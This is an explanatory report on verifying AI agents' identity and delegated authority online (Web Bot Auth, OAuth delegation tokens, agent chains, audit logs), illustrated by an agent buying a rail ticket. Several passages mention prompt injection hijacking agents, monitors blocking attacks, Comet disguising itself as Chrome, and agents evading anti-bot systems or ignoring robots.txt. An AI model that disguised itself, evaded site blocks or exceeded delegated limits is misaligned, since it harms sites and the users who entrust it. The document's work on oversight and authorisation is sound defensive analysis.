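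Sampling means checking a random share of actions, usually afterwards. If a reviewer examines a share *s* of actions and recognises a bad one with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one of *n* bad actions is 1 − (1 − *sd*)^*n*. Reviewing 5% of actions and recognising half of the bad ones gives a 2.5% chance of catching a single bad action, a 40% chance of catching at least one of twenty, and a 92% chance of catching at least one of a hundred. Sampling can therefore help find an agent that keeps making small, reversible mistakes, but it is nearly useless against one large theft.

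Automated review can take over many of the decisions. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that blocked actions when it detected a violation or lacked the evidence to decide. Across 120 attacks on each of two agents, it reduced the number of successful attacks from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The monitor did better than the human reviewers, but its decisions aren't evidence that Ana approved an action.

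A spending cap limits the loss when nobody reviews an action. The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes "AI wallets" that a customer funds in advance so that an agent can spend the money without asking each time. With €150 in such a wallet, Ana's agent could buy the €138 ticket while she was in her meeting, and a hijacked agent could spend no more than €150. The rail company would be relying on Ana's delegation to the agent instead of her approval of this purchase.

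## Must an agent say it is one, and how can a site check who runs it?

Before the rail company relies on permission that Ana gave to an agent, it needs to know which agent it is dealing with. Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their user-agent string and internet address. The user-agent string is a line of text that software sends to identify itself, but anyone can copy it. Operators often rent internet addresses from cloud companies, which may later assign them to someone else. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 AI agents, found only seven whose operators publish both a stable string and stable addresses. Six agents use a string resembling Chrome's and a home or local address, so they look like ordinary people browsing.

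Web Bot Auth is a newer method, in which the agent signs its requests to the site.

### How an agent signs a web request

Software sends a site a request whenever it loads a page or submits a form. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, specify how an agent can sign one. If Ana's agent used the method, it would go like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a key pair. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a file on its own domain, agent.example.
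2. The agent prepares a request to the rail site, rail.example. It signs at least the name rail.example and the address agent.example, together with the time, an expiry time and a short identifier for the key.
3. It adds the signature to the request, along with a list of what it signed and the address agent.example.
4. The rail site fetches the public key from agent.example and keeps a copy for later requests.
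5. The site verifies the signature and checks that it hasn't expired. It then applies its own rules for agent.example, such as a limit on searches per minute.

Slightly simplified, the request looks like this:

```
GET /search HTTP/1.1
Host: rail.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796460000; expires=1796460060;
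                 keyid="ba3e64=="; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:abc==:
```

An impostor could write Google's address in the third line, but couldn't produce a signature that matches the key Google publishes there.

The minimum signature covers the name of the site ("@authority") but not the page or the contents of a form. Anyone who obtained a copy of the request could therefore reuse its signature on a different request to the same site until the signature expired. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check for reused signatures (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). An agent can also sign the page address and a hash of the form's contents. The hash is optional, but it matters for a purchase, because the form would normally contain the dates and fare that the agent submits.

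Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. If a thief steals the operator's private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its file, but sites will keep accepting the stolen key until they refresh their copies. With the storage time in the draft's example, that could take a day.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a private key for agent.example signed those parts of the request. If the rail company knows which business controls that address, the signature is good evidence of which operator sent the request. Meunier and Major write that the signature alone "says nothing about who operates the Agent". It also does not show whether the agent is benign or the request authorised.

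For example, the owner of MJ Rathbun could have registered a domain and signed everything the agent sent. The matplotlib maintainers could then have recognised the agent whenever it came back, and blocked it. They still wouldn't have known whose it was, and the owner could have started again with a new domain. The draft protocol is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, so it isn't designed to prevent this. A signature also doesn't show that the sender is an AI agent, since an ordinary script can use the same key, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

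The signature also doesn't identify Ana. The draft warns that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person, and suggests keys that represent a company or product instead. Many customers would then share one key. If one of them were a reseller buying up cheap seats, the rail company could either block the whole agent and lose Ana's business, or put up with the reseller. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act on one account behind a shared agent. That should let the company stop the reseller and still sell to Ana, but the ID wouldn't show her €150 limit.

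The protocol has no way to express such a limit. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for recording the terms on which agents use websites, argues that Web Bot Auth still needs a format for tokens that carry a principal's permission. If Ana's agent works through a browser run by another company, the agent and the browser company can both sign the request, but even two signatures don't establish permission. The rail company then knows that the browser company forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not whether the agent had authorised the browser company to act for it.

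### Which agents sign their requests?

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025, and an IETF working group adopted it on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft, although the group had planned to submit finished specifications for approval in April 2026, according to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*.

Companies started using the protocol before the group adopted it. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests when the index came out in February 2026. Google has since begun testing signatures with some of its agents. Its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says Google doesn't yet sign every request from those agents, and advises sites to keep checking internet addresses too. Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID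 in a quiet test*, Meta began signing requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it, and few of them carry a signature so far. On the receiving side, Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and the e-commerce company Shopify is among those that have added support.

With adoption this patchy, the rail company can't infer much from a missing signature. The request might come from Ana herself, from an agent whose operator hasn't started signing, or from an agent that is hiding. Wang and colleagues consider voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth ineffective against agents that hide, so the company has to rely on fingerprinting to detect them.

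### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature for shopping, and Mastercard's Agent Pay is built on it too. According to *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), Visa adds a register of agents and a way to link an agent's visit to a customer and a payment.

Suppose Visa has accepted the operator of Ana's agent. Under Visa's specification, the agent signs the page address and a one-time number as well as the site's name, so a copied signature doesn't work on another page or a second time. A label in the signature shows whether the agent is there to browse or to pay. The agent can also send signed information that helps the rail company recognise Ana as an existing customer. The company, or the network provider in front of its site, checks all this with the agent's registered key.

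This gives the company more assurance than an unfamiliar web address would, because Visa has some idea who the operator is and the operator presumably risks losing its registration if it cheats. But the agent, not Ana, produces these signatures, so they are evidence only that a registered agent claims to be shopping for her. The company needs something else to establish what she allowed it to spend.

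### Who decides which agents to accept?

Any site can verify a signature, but it still has to decide which addresses to let in. A small rail company is unlikely to research hundreds of operators, so it will probably rely on a list that someone else keeps.

Cloudflare keeps the most important lists of recognised bots and agents. Operators apply through a form in its dashboard to join either its list of verified bots or its list of signed agents, which end users direct (Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes the process). *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), a post on the company's blog, reports that more than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare's network, including 36% of the most-visited sites. An agent that Cloudflare doesn't recognise could have trouble on a large part of the web, even if most of those sites had never considered whether to admit it.

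*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that websites mostly refuse AI agents, and that a few intermediaries enforce these refusals for many sites. As a remedy, the study favours signed requests, which would let an operator prove its identity without owning a block of internet addresses. Owning a block is expensive for people who run research tools or agents built on open software.

But signing only helps a new agent if the intermediaries then accept it. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* argues that new and niche agents will start at a disadvantage if the widely accepted sign of a good agent depends on one network's register and policy. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It first used the signatures in its verified-bots programme on 1 July 2025, the same day it opened a trial of a service that charges AI crawlers for access. As Rijo notes, a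 site can't charge a crawler without knowing which one it is.

To address this, Cloudflare proposed an open format for such lists in *Beyond IP lists* (2025). Any site could use a list in this format to find the keys it needs to verify agents. An association of rail companies could then publish its own list, and Ana's agent wouldn't need Cloudflare's approval to buy a ticket from one of its members. The IETF working group has also committed to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks". However, it has ruled out assigning reputations to bots, so somebody else will have to decide which agents deserve access.

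An open format makes it easier for sites to switch away from Cloudflare's list, but many will probably keep their provider's defaults. Since 2025, for example, Cloudflare has blocked AI training crawlers on every new domain unless the owner chooses otherwise.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over Comet

A site can more easily turn away an agent that identifies itself. This was part of the dispute over Comet, the Perplexity browser whose Assistant shops inside a customer's own session.

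Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's Assistant. Amazon also says that the companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, and that Perplexity broke the agreement by disguising its bot as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

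Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. It also alleged that the Comet browser broke its terms of service, made shopping worse and put customers' privacy at risk. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon also argued that visits by AI forced it to filter out false ad views before it could charge advertisers. On appeal, Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law (Konnath (2026), in *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*).

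Perplexity argued that Amazon had suffered no real harm, and has said publicly that an assistant working for a logged-in customer should have the same permissions as the customer. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the civil-liberties group ACLU urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the computer-crime laws.

In March, Amazon won an injunction ordering Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of the store. The appeals court suspended the injunction, then threw it out on 4 August. This was the first federal appeals court ruling on how the Act applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim because the customer, rather than Perplexity, accesses the store with the Assistant's help. They also found that an injunction would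 burden Perplexity unnecessarily and hold back a new technology.

The court declined to reconsider in September, but the lawsuit isn't over. The August decision sent the case back to the district court, and the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them, as Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* reports.

### Is the customer's permission enough if the site objects?

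Under the computer-crime laws, and on the facts of this case so far, the customer's permission is probably enough. That depends heavily on Comet contacting Amazon only from the customer's machine. Many other agents use a browser in the cloud, so their requests come from the operator's computers. A court could more easily find that such an operator was itself accessing the store, even if it was following the same instruction from the same customer.

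The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to serve the Assistant. A shop can set its own terms, try to block agents, or close the account of a customer who uses one. Ana's permission lets the agent act for her, but it doesn't oblige the rail company to deal with it.

People already use password managers and screen readers without asking each site. A shop that could forbid any software it disliked would have a lot of control over its customers' computers, and could block an assistant that compares its prices with a competitor's. But Ana can't consent to costs that fall on others. If her agent loads a thousand pages to find one ticket, or someone hijacks it and buys a ticket she then disputes, the rail company may have to pay. The company's objection is strongest for harms like these, though a rate limit or a fresh approval would often address them without a ban.

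AI companies disagree about how much a site's objection should count. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular bots to stay away. If the file tells ChatGPT's fetcher to stay away, ChatGPT won't open the page even when a user asks it to. Google's equivalent, Google-Agent, doesn't follow such requests, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*, so a site has to block it with the tools it would use against a human visitor. Browser Use, whose software lets AI models operate a browser, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems.

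Current incentives discourage agents from identifying themselves, because sites may refuse those that do. Comet's Assistant did not identify itself, and Perplexity is still allowed, for now, to offer it to Amazon's customers. More agents would presumably identify themselves if sites offered something in return, such as fewer CAPTCHAs or a higher search limit.

### What disclosure laws require

Laws that require AI systems to identify themselves are mostly about telling people, not websites.

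Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI. They must be told by the start of the interaction, unless it is already obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, but not this duty. Under Article 50, it proposed extra time only for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way.

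If Ana's agent fills in the booking form, it deals only with the rail company's computers, so this duty doesn't seem to apply. If the agent opens a chat with an employee to ask about a refund, it is interacting with a person, and its provider would have to make sure the employee finds out it is an AI. The same goes for an agent that answers a group chat from its owner's account, like the one on WhatsApp that DiResta described.

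American state laws are narrower. California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must say so if the consumer clearly asks. Maine prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they give clear notice that it is not.

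Utah's and Maine's laws protect customers from a business's bot, whereas Ana is a customer sending a bot to a business. California's law is less specific about which side the bot acts for, but an agent that buys a ticket at the listed price without disclosing what it is probably isn't deceiving anyone into a sale. None of these laws appears to require her agent to identify itself to the rail company's website, so the company would have to require that in its own terms.

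It is hard to establish whether agents actually say they are AI. For 21 of its 30 agents, the AI Agent Index found no documentation that they disclose this by default to users or third parties.

### Services that want to keep people out

Some services have the opposite problem. Moltbook is meant for AI agents, but people can pose as agents there. Web Bot Auth can't stop them, because a person can sign a request with an agent's key.

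Xu and colleagues propose aCAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for an agent but too hard for a person or a simple script to pass in the time allowed. The server generates a scenario in ordinary language, and the visitor has to work out from it which web addresses to contact and in what order, using information from earlier steps. This tests whether the visitor can act, reason and remember. The time limit has to be much longer than an AI needs and much shorter than a person needs. A person could understand the instructions but would take too long to read them and respond. Earlier tests of this kind asked for things like hash calculations, which a ten-line script can do, so passing them shows only that the visitor is a computer.

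The evidence for aCAPTCHA is preliminary. Xu and colleagues tested it on real agents but simulated the human participants with a model of how fast people think, so they haven't shown that real people fail it. A person could also have an agent pass the test and then write the posts without the agent.

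## How do existing login systems certify that an agent may act for someone?

A signed web request shows the rail company which operator runs Ana's agent, but not whether Ana asked it to buy a ticket. Many login systems can already record that kind of permission with a standard called OAuth. It lets software use an account without the owner's password, as when an app asks to see someone's calendar and they press "Allow". OAuth is nearly two decades old, according to Flanagan's *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026). OpenID Connect extends OAuth with a signed statement about who logged in.

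### How Ana's agent gets a token

Suppose the rail company accepts tokens from Ana's login provider. Her agent could get one like this:

1. The agent's software creates a random secret. It sends Ana's browser to the provider with a hash of the secret and a list of the permissions it wants.
2. Ana signs in on the provider's own page, so the agent's software doesn't receive her password.
3. The provider shows her what the agent wants to do, and she agrees.
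4. The provider sends her browser back to the agent's software with a one-time code.
5. The software sends the code and the secret to the provider. The provider checks the secret against the hash from step 1 and returns an access token.
6. The software attaches the token to its requests to the rail company, which checks the provider's signature, the expiry time and the permissions.

A thief who intercepts the code in step 4 can't use it, because step 5 also requires the secret.

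Ana has to agree in step 3 herself, so the provider may want her fingerprint, or an approval on her phone through CIBA.

The access token might last an hour. If the agent needs several days to find a cheap fare, the provider can also give it a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens while Ana is away. If she withdraws her permission, the provider stops issuing new ones. The agent's current access token may keep working until it expires, unless the rail company checks with the provider that each token it receives is still valid.

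### Impersonation and delegation

The provider could give the agent a token that names only Ana. This is impersonation, because the rail company's records would show Ana making every search and purchase. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of an employee's agent that follows a malicious instruction on a web page and exports a list of customers at 2 a.m. The company's logs would show an employee running an ordinary export, with no sign that software had done it.

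With delegation, the token names both Ana and her agent. The rail company could then let the agent book trains but not change Ana's password, and it could block the agent without locking Ana out. The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper, edited by South, recommends replacing impersonation with delegation.

This works only if the agent uses its own token. An agent in Ana's logged-in browser sends her session cookie instead. South points out that agents operating a visual interface bypass these controls.

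### A token with a €150 limit

Here is what the contents of a delegation token for Ana's ticket might look like:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "ana-7f3c",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-42" },
  "aud": "https://rail.example",
  "scope": "search book",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "rail_ticket_purchase",
    "journey": "return",
    "travel_from": "2027-03-08",
    "travel_until": "2027-03-14",
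    "max_amount": "150.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  }],
  "iat": 1796460000,
  "exp": 1796463600
}
```

| Field | What it means |
|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The login provider that signed the token. The rail company uses this provider's public key to check the signature. |
| sub (subject) | Ana, whose authority the agent is using. The provider can give each company a different identifier for her, which makes it harder for them to match their records. |
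| act (actor) | The agent that is using the token. |
| aud (audience) | The company that should accept the token. Any other company should refuse it. |
| scope | The general actions that Ana allowed. Changing her password isn't one of them. |
| authorization_details | The limits on the purchase, including the dates and the €150. |
| iat and exp | When the provider issued the token and when it expires, one hour later. |

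The provider signs all of this, so the agent can't change the €150 limit to €500. The rail company's software can accept a €138 ticket and refuse a €180 one without asking Ana.

The "max_amount" field is made up for this example. The Rich Authorization Requests standard lets companies define such fields, but the provider and the rail company have to agree on what they mean. If the company reads €150 as a limit on each purchase, the agent can buy two €138 tickets. If Ana meant €150 in total, the company has to record what the agent has already spent and carry that record over when the agent gets a new token an hour later. If Ana gives the agent similar tokens for two rail companies, it could spend €150 at each, because neither company sees what it spent at the other.

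A thief could also copy the token and use it elsewhere. To prevent this, the provider can use a standard called DPoP, which ties the token to a private key held by the agent's software. The software then has to sign each request with that key.

The AI model doesn't need to see the token or the key, since the software around it can attach them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) would forbid giving the model access to any credentials, because a prompt injection could trick it into revealing them. Even without that access, an injection could make the agent buy the wrong ticket for less than €150.

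### Turning Ana's instructions into limits

Someone has to turn Ana's request into the fields of a token. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to do this as part of a system with three tokens:

- The user's ID token comes from the login provider and identifies Ana, as in an ordinary OpenID Connect login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
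- The delegation token lets the agent act for Ana. She signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, along with her limits and an expiry time.

The references tie the permission to one person and one agent, so another agent can't combine Ana's delegation token with its own ID token. Ana's signature also gives the rail company evidence from Ana herself that she agreed, whereas with an ordinary access token the company has to rely on the provider for that.

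The agent-ID token is useful when a service needs to account for an agent's limitations. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, but the patient's record includes a video. It makes a diagnosis from the text and adds a standard warning that it didn't use all the information, but the doctor overlooks the warning. If the login had used an agent-ID token that included this limitation, the portal could have asked the doctor to watch the video.

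The translation of Ana's request would work roughly like this:

1. Ana writes, "Buy a return ticket for the week of 8 March, for at most €150."
2. A language model turns this into precise fields, such as dates and a maximum price.
3. Ana checks the fields, corrects them if necessary and approves them.
4. Ordinary software enforces the approved fields.

A prompt injection might make the agent try to buy a €180 ticket, but it can't change the spending limit that the rail company's software checks the price against. South and colleagues therefore don't consider natural-language instructions reliable enough to enforce limits on their own.

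They recommend starting with limits on resources, such as which files an agent may read or which websites it may use, because software can enforce these precisely. Rules for open-ended tasks are much harder to write. If Ana also asked for "a convenient train", her agent could try to comply, but the rail company would have no way to check whether it had.

The translation is the weak point. The model could misread "the week of 8 March" as the seven days before that date, and Ana might not notice. An attacker might also use prompt injection at this stage to get broader limits than she intended. South and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave testing the translation's reliability to future work. People may also give the model little to translate, since most of the rules in Yan's experiment told the agent to ask.

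The login provider could also track which services Ana's agents use, because it issues and checks their tokens. Giving her a different identifier at each service doesn't prevent this, since the provider knows them all.

### Where OAuth works well for agents and where it doesn't

The OpenID Foundation paper concludes that OAuth suits agents that stay within one trust domain, a group of systems that rely on the same authority. A typical case is an employee's agent that uses the employer's internal tools. The employer can set the agent's permissions in one place and remove them when the employee leaves. OAuth also works when a consumer connects an AI tool to an existing account, such as email, and is present to approve it.

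OAuth works less well when several people share an agent, because it was designed for permission from one person at a time. Suppose a team adds an agent to its group chat, and only the manager is allowed to see salaries. If the manager asks about salaries, the agent is allowed to look them up, but everyone in the chat would see its answer. South reports that no popular protocol supports shared agents.

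Software between the agent and the service causes another problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a leading way of connecting AI models to outside tools, had no authentication at first and now uses OAuth, which lets an agent prove its identity to an MCP server. But MCP doesn't fully standardise how that server should identify itself when it contacts another service, such as the code-hosting site GitHub, for the agent. Developers often build their own solutions, which could fail to pass on the person's name or the limits on what the agent may do.

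MCP also let new software register automatically with any server. This makes it easy to connect a new agent, but South warns that it creates large numbers of anonymous clients. The rail company could end up with a registration for "agent-42" without knowing who runs it. If each AI company responded by inventing its own identity system, the rail company would have to support them all.

### Passing a task from one agent to another

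Ana's agent may delegate some of the work to other agents. Suppose it finds the €138 ticket and gives the purchase to a booking agent, which asks a seat agent to find a window seat.

| Agent | What it may do | Spending limit | Trains | Permission lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent | Search and book | €150 | Any return journey from 8 to 14 March | 60 minutes |
| Booking agent | Book once | €138 | The two chosen trains | 10 minutes |
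| Seat agent | View free seats | None | The two chosen trains | 2 minutes |

Each agent has no more authority than the agent before it. If *A*₀ is the set of actions that Ana allowed and *A*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ᵢ at every step, then *A*ₙ ⊆ *A*₀, so the last agent can't do anything that Ana didn't allow, however long the chain is. If one step adds authority, this guarantee fails for every agent after it. For example, if the booking agent could give the seat agent permission to buy tickets for €500, an attacker would only have to hijack the seat agent to spend that much.

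This rule doesn't protect a shared budget. Ana's agent could authorize two booking agents to spend €138 each, which is below €150, but together they could spend €276. Either the authorized amounts must add up to no more than €150, or someone has to keep a running total of spending.

South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent should also state how it understands its permission. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it will have read-only access to the amounts and vendor names in one dataset. The user or the first agent approves this, and the system keeps a record. This could catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it.

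OAuth can handle one step of such a chain with token exchange, which became a standard in January 2020. The booking agent could use it as follows:

1. Ana's agent gives the booking agent its token for Ana's trip.
2. The booking agent sends the login provider this token and a token that proves its own identity. It asks for permission to buy the chosen ticket for €138.
3. The provider checks both tokens. It also checks that the booking agent may act for Ana and that the new permission fits within the old one.
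4. The provider issues a new token with the narrower limits.

The new token still names Ana as the subject, and it lists the agents with the current one on the outside:

```
"sub": "ana-7f3c",
"act": {
  "sub": "booking-agent-9",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-42" }
}
```

Under the standard, the rail company bases its decision on the current actor, here the booking agent, and treats earlier actors as background information. The standard leaves it to the provider to check that authority has narrowed. The company sees a €138 limit with the provider's signature, but it can't tell from the token that the earlier limit was €150. This is acceptable if the company trusts the provider.

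### When the chain crosses companies

Suppose the booking agent belongs to a travel agency that has its own login provider. The rail company then receives a token from a provider it may never have dealt with. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation*, an individual's draft from August 2026, notes that two such companies generally have no prior agreement about the interaction. Even if the rail company accepts the agency's signature, it has no direct evidence that Ana allowed the purchase or that the agency respected her limit.

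The companies may also use the same field differently. In token exchange, the subject is the person and the actor is the agent. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) shows a sample token in which the subject is the agent and the person appears in a separate list. The paper describes its field names as placeholders. But if a token were arranged this way, a rail company that expected the subject to be the person would record the agent as its customer.

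Cancelling permission also becomes harder. If Ana withdraws it at her own provider, the agency's provider may not find out, and the booking agent's token could remain valid. *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, 2026) lists the lack of consistent revocation among the gaps in how businesses already use agents. A short expiry time limits the damage, but the agent could still buy a ticket after Ana has tried to stop it.

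### Draft standards for agents

Several IETF proposals are meant to fill these gaps. Anyone can submit an individual draft. A working group that adopts one agrees to develop it but can still change or abandon it.

| Specification | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives software limited access to an account | Standard |
| Token exchange | Replaces one token with another that can name both a person and an agent | Standard |
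| Rich Authorization Requests | Adds detailed limits to a permission | Standard |
| DPoP | Ties a token to a private key | Standard |
| Agents as workloads | Gives each agent an identity and short-lived credentials | Working-group draft |
| Identity chaining and identity assertion grants | Carry identity from one login system to another | Working-group drafts |
| Verifiable actor chains | Let others check which agents took part | Individual draft |

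**Agents as workloads.** A workload is a running piece of software that needs access to other systems, and companies already have ways to identify such software. Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, want to use the same methods for AI agents. Each agent would have a unique identifier. Before issuing a credential, the system would check details such as where the agent runs and whether someone has altered its software. The credential would expire quickly, so a stolen copy would soon stop working, and the system would automatically renew the agent's own.

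This gives the rail company better evidence of which software is making a request. Ana's permission would still come through OAuth, and Kasselman and colleagues leave open how to translate her request into limits. It's also unclear what one identifier should cover. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that participants at an IETF meeting in November discussed whether OAuth's identifiers refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. If all copies of the booking agent shared an identifier, the rail company couldn't use it to block one hijacked copy without blocking the rest.

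**Cross-company identity assertions.** These proposals let one company's login system vouch for someone or something to another's. In Ana's case, it could work like this:

1. The travel agency's provider signs a statement that identifies the booking agent and is valid only at the rail company.
2. The agent presents the statement to the rail company's own authorisation server, the system that issues its tokens.
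3. The server verifies the signature with the agency provider's published key and decides what the agent may do.
4. It issues a token that the rail company's other systems already understand.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual draft from an Anthropic employee, adapts this approach for platforms that host many agents for each customer. The rail company would set up trust once for each customer's issuer on the platform, instead of registering every agent. It would still have to decide which issuers to trust.

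A statement that identifies an agent also doesn't prove that Ana gave it permission. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), another individual draft, would combine cross-company identity with evidence of the user's consent and a record of each delegation.

**Verifiable actor chains.** The list of agents in an ordinary token is only as reliable as the provider that issued the token. A verifiable chain would let the rail company check the earlier steps itself. For example, each party could sign its own step together with a hash of the step before. If the agency removed Ana's agent from the list, the next hash would no longer match. If every step also included the limits, the company could check that no step widened them. Some credentials also let agents narrow their own authority without a central server. But a chain can't reveal an agent that never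 signed it, so the booking agent could still secretly give the work to someone else.

There may be too many proposals for the standards groups to handle. At an OAuth meeting in June 2026, the identity specialist George Fletcher reported that an AI-assisted search had found 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, according to IETF minutes (2026). Two competing proposals are both called AAuth. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) explains that one would extend OAuth and the other now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation. A rail company that built its system around one of these drafts now might have to rebuild it later.

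### The NIST project

In February 2026, NIST proposed a project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST asked for comments until 2 April on questions including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to give it only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

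NIST received more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a 10 November talk by a co-author of the proposal, still describes the demonstration project as planned. NIST intends to build examples with commercial products and publish a practical guide.

The guide may not help the rail company much with Ana, because Booth and colleagues want to concentrate on agents that businesses use internally and have more control over. The first phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, though later phases could cover agents that work for individuals.

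### The AUDIT proposal

Even with good tokens, a chain of agents can produce the wrong result. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Any of the three agents could have made the mistake, and the user can't tell which one to blame when asking for a refund.

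AUDIT is a proposal for a common way to record what happened. The user's software would record the request, each agent would record its actions and any authority it passed on, and the airline would record the order it received. All the records would share a trace number. If the first agent's record showed "cheap fare" and the agency's order showed "business class", an auditor would know to look at the agency's agent.

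The airline's record matters because an agent's account of its own actions may be wrong. The records could carry attestations about the software that produced them, and an independent log could make it hard to alter or deny a record later. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the system would fail if a service refused to record what happened or if everyone involved colluded. The system is meant to explain a mistake afterwards, so it wouldn't stop the purchase.

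Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May for a session aimed at forming a working group. The IETF declined on 6 July, and the request's public history gives no reason. The proposal returned as a session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, with an agenda covering its scope, possible uses and a draft charter. Such sessions help the IETF decide whether to start a working group, but they don't create one.

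Detailed records could expose a lot about people who use agents. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for an affordable flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record that carried the whole request along the chain would reveal the medical condition and the job search as well as the booking. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest keeping only a hash of a conversation in the shared log and using different trace numbers for different services. They also suggest replacing the list of earlier agents with an opaque identifier when a task moves to another company. The rail company would then learn less about Ana, but in a dispute it would need help from whoever could match that identifier to the original list.

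## Can authority be certified without a central login provider?

With OAuth, Ana's agents lose access if her login provider closes her account. Ana could instead sign the permission herself with a key on her phone, and the rail company could check her signature without contacting a login provider.

### A permission signed with Ana's own key

Ana needs a way to publish her public key and a standard format for the permission. She can publish the key with a decentralised identifier, or DID, a string such as did:web:ana.example that software can use to find a short document listing her public keys. With this type of DID, the document is on a website that Ana controls. Other types store it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, or use the public key itself as the identifier, so there is nothing to look up.

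For the permission she can use a verifiable credential. Most credentials record a fact about their holder, such as being a student, but a credential can also record what its holder may do. The purchase could work like this:

1. The agent's software creates a key pair and sends the public key to Ana's wallet, the app that holds her keys and credentials.
2. The wallet shows Ana the terms: a return ticket from Madrid to Barcelona, between 8 and 14 March, for at most €150, with the permission expiring in 24 hours. She approves with her fingerprint, and the wallet signs a credential containing these terms and the agent's public key.
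3. The agent finds the €138 ticket and sends the rail company the order and the credential.
4. The company replies with a random challenge, which the agent signs with its private key. Someone who had merely copied the credential couldn't do this.
5. The company looks up Ana's public key and verifies her signature. It then compares the order with her terms and checks that she hasn't cancelled the credential.

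By presenting the credential, the agent also reveals that Ana is willing to pay €150, and the company could use this to charge her more next time. A zero-knowledge proof could show that €138 is within her limit without revealing the limit.

### Passing a narrower permission to another agent

Ana's agent can delegate the purchase to a booking agent by signing a new permission with its own key, without asking Ana or a login provider.

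| | Ana's permission | The agent's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Ana | Ana's agent |
| Given to | Ana's agent | Booking agent |
| Journey | Madrid–Barcelona return | Madrid–Barcelona return |
| Dates | Any days from 8 to 14 March | Out on 8 March, back on 12 March |
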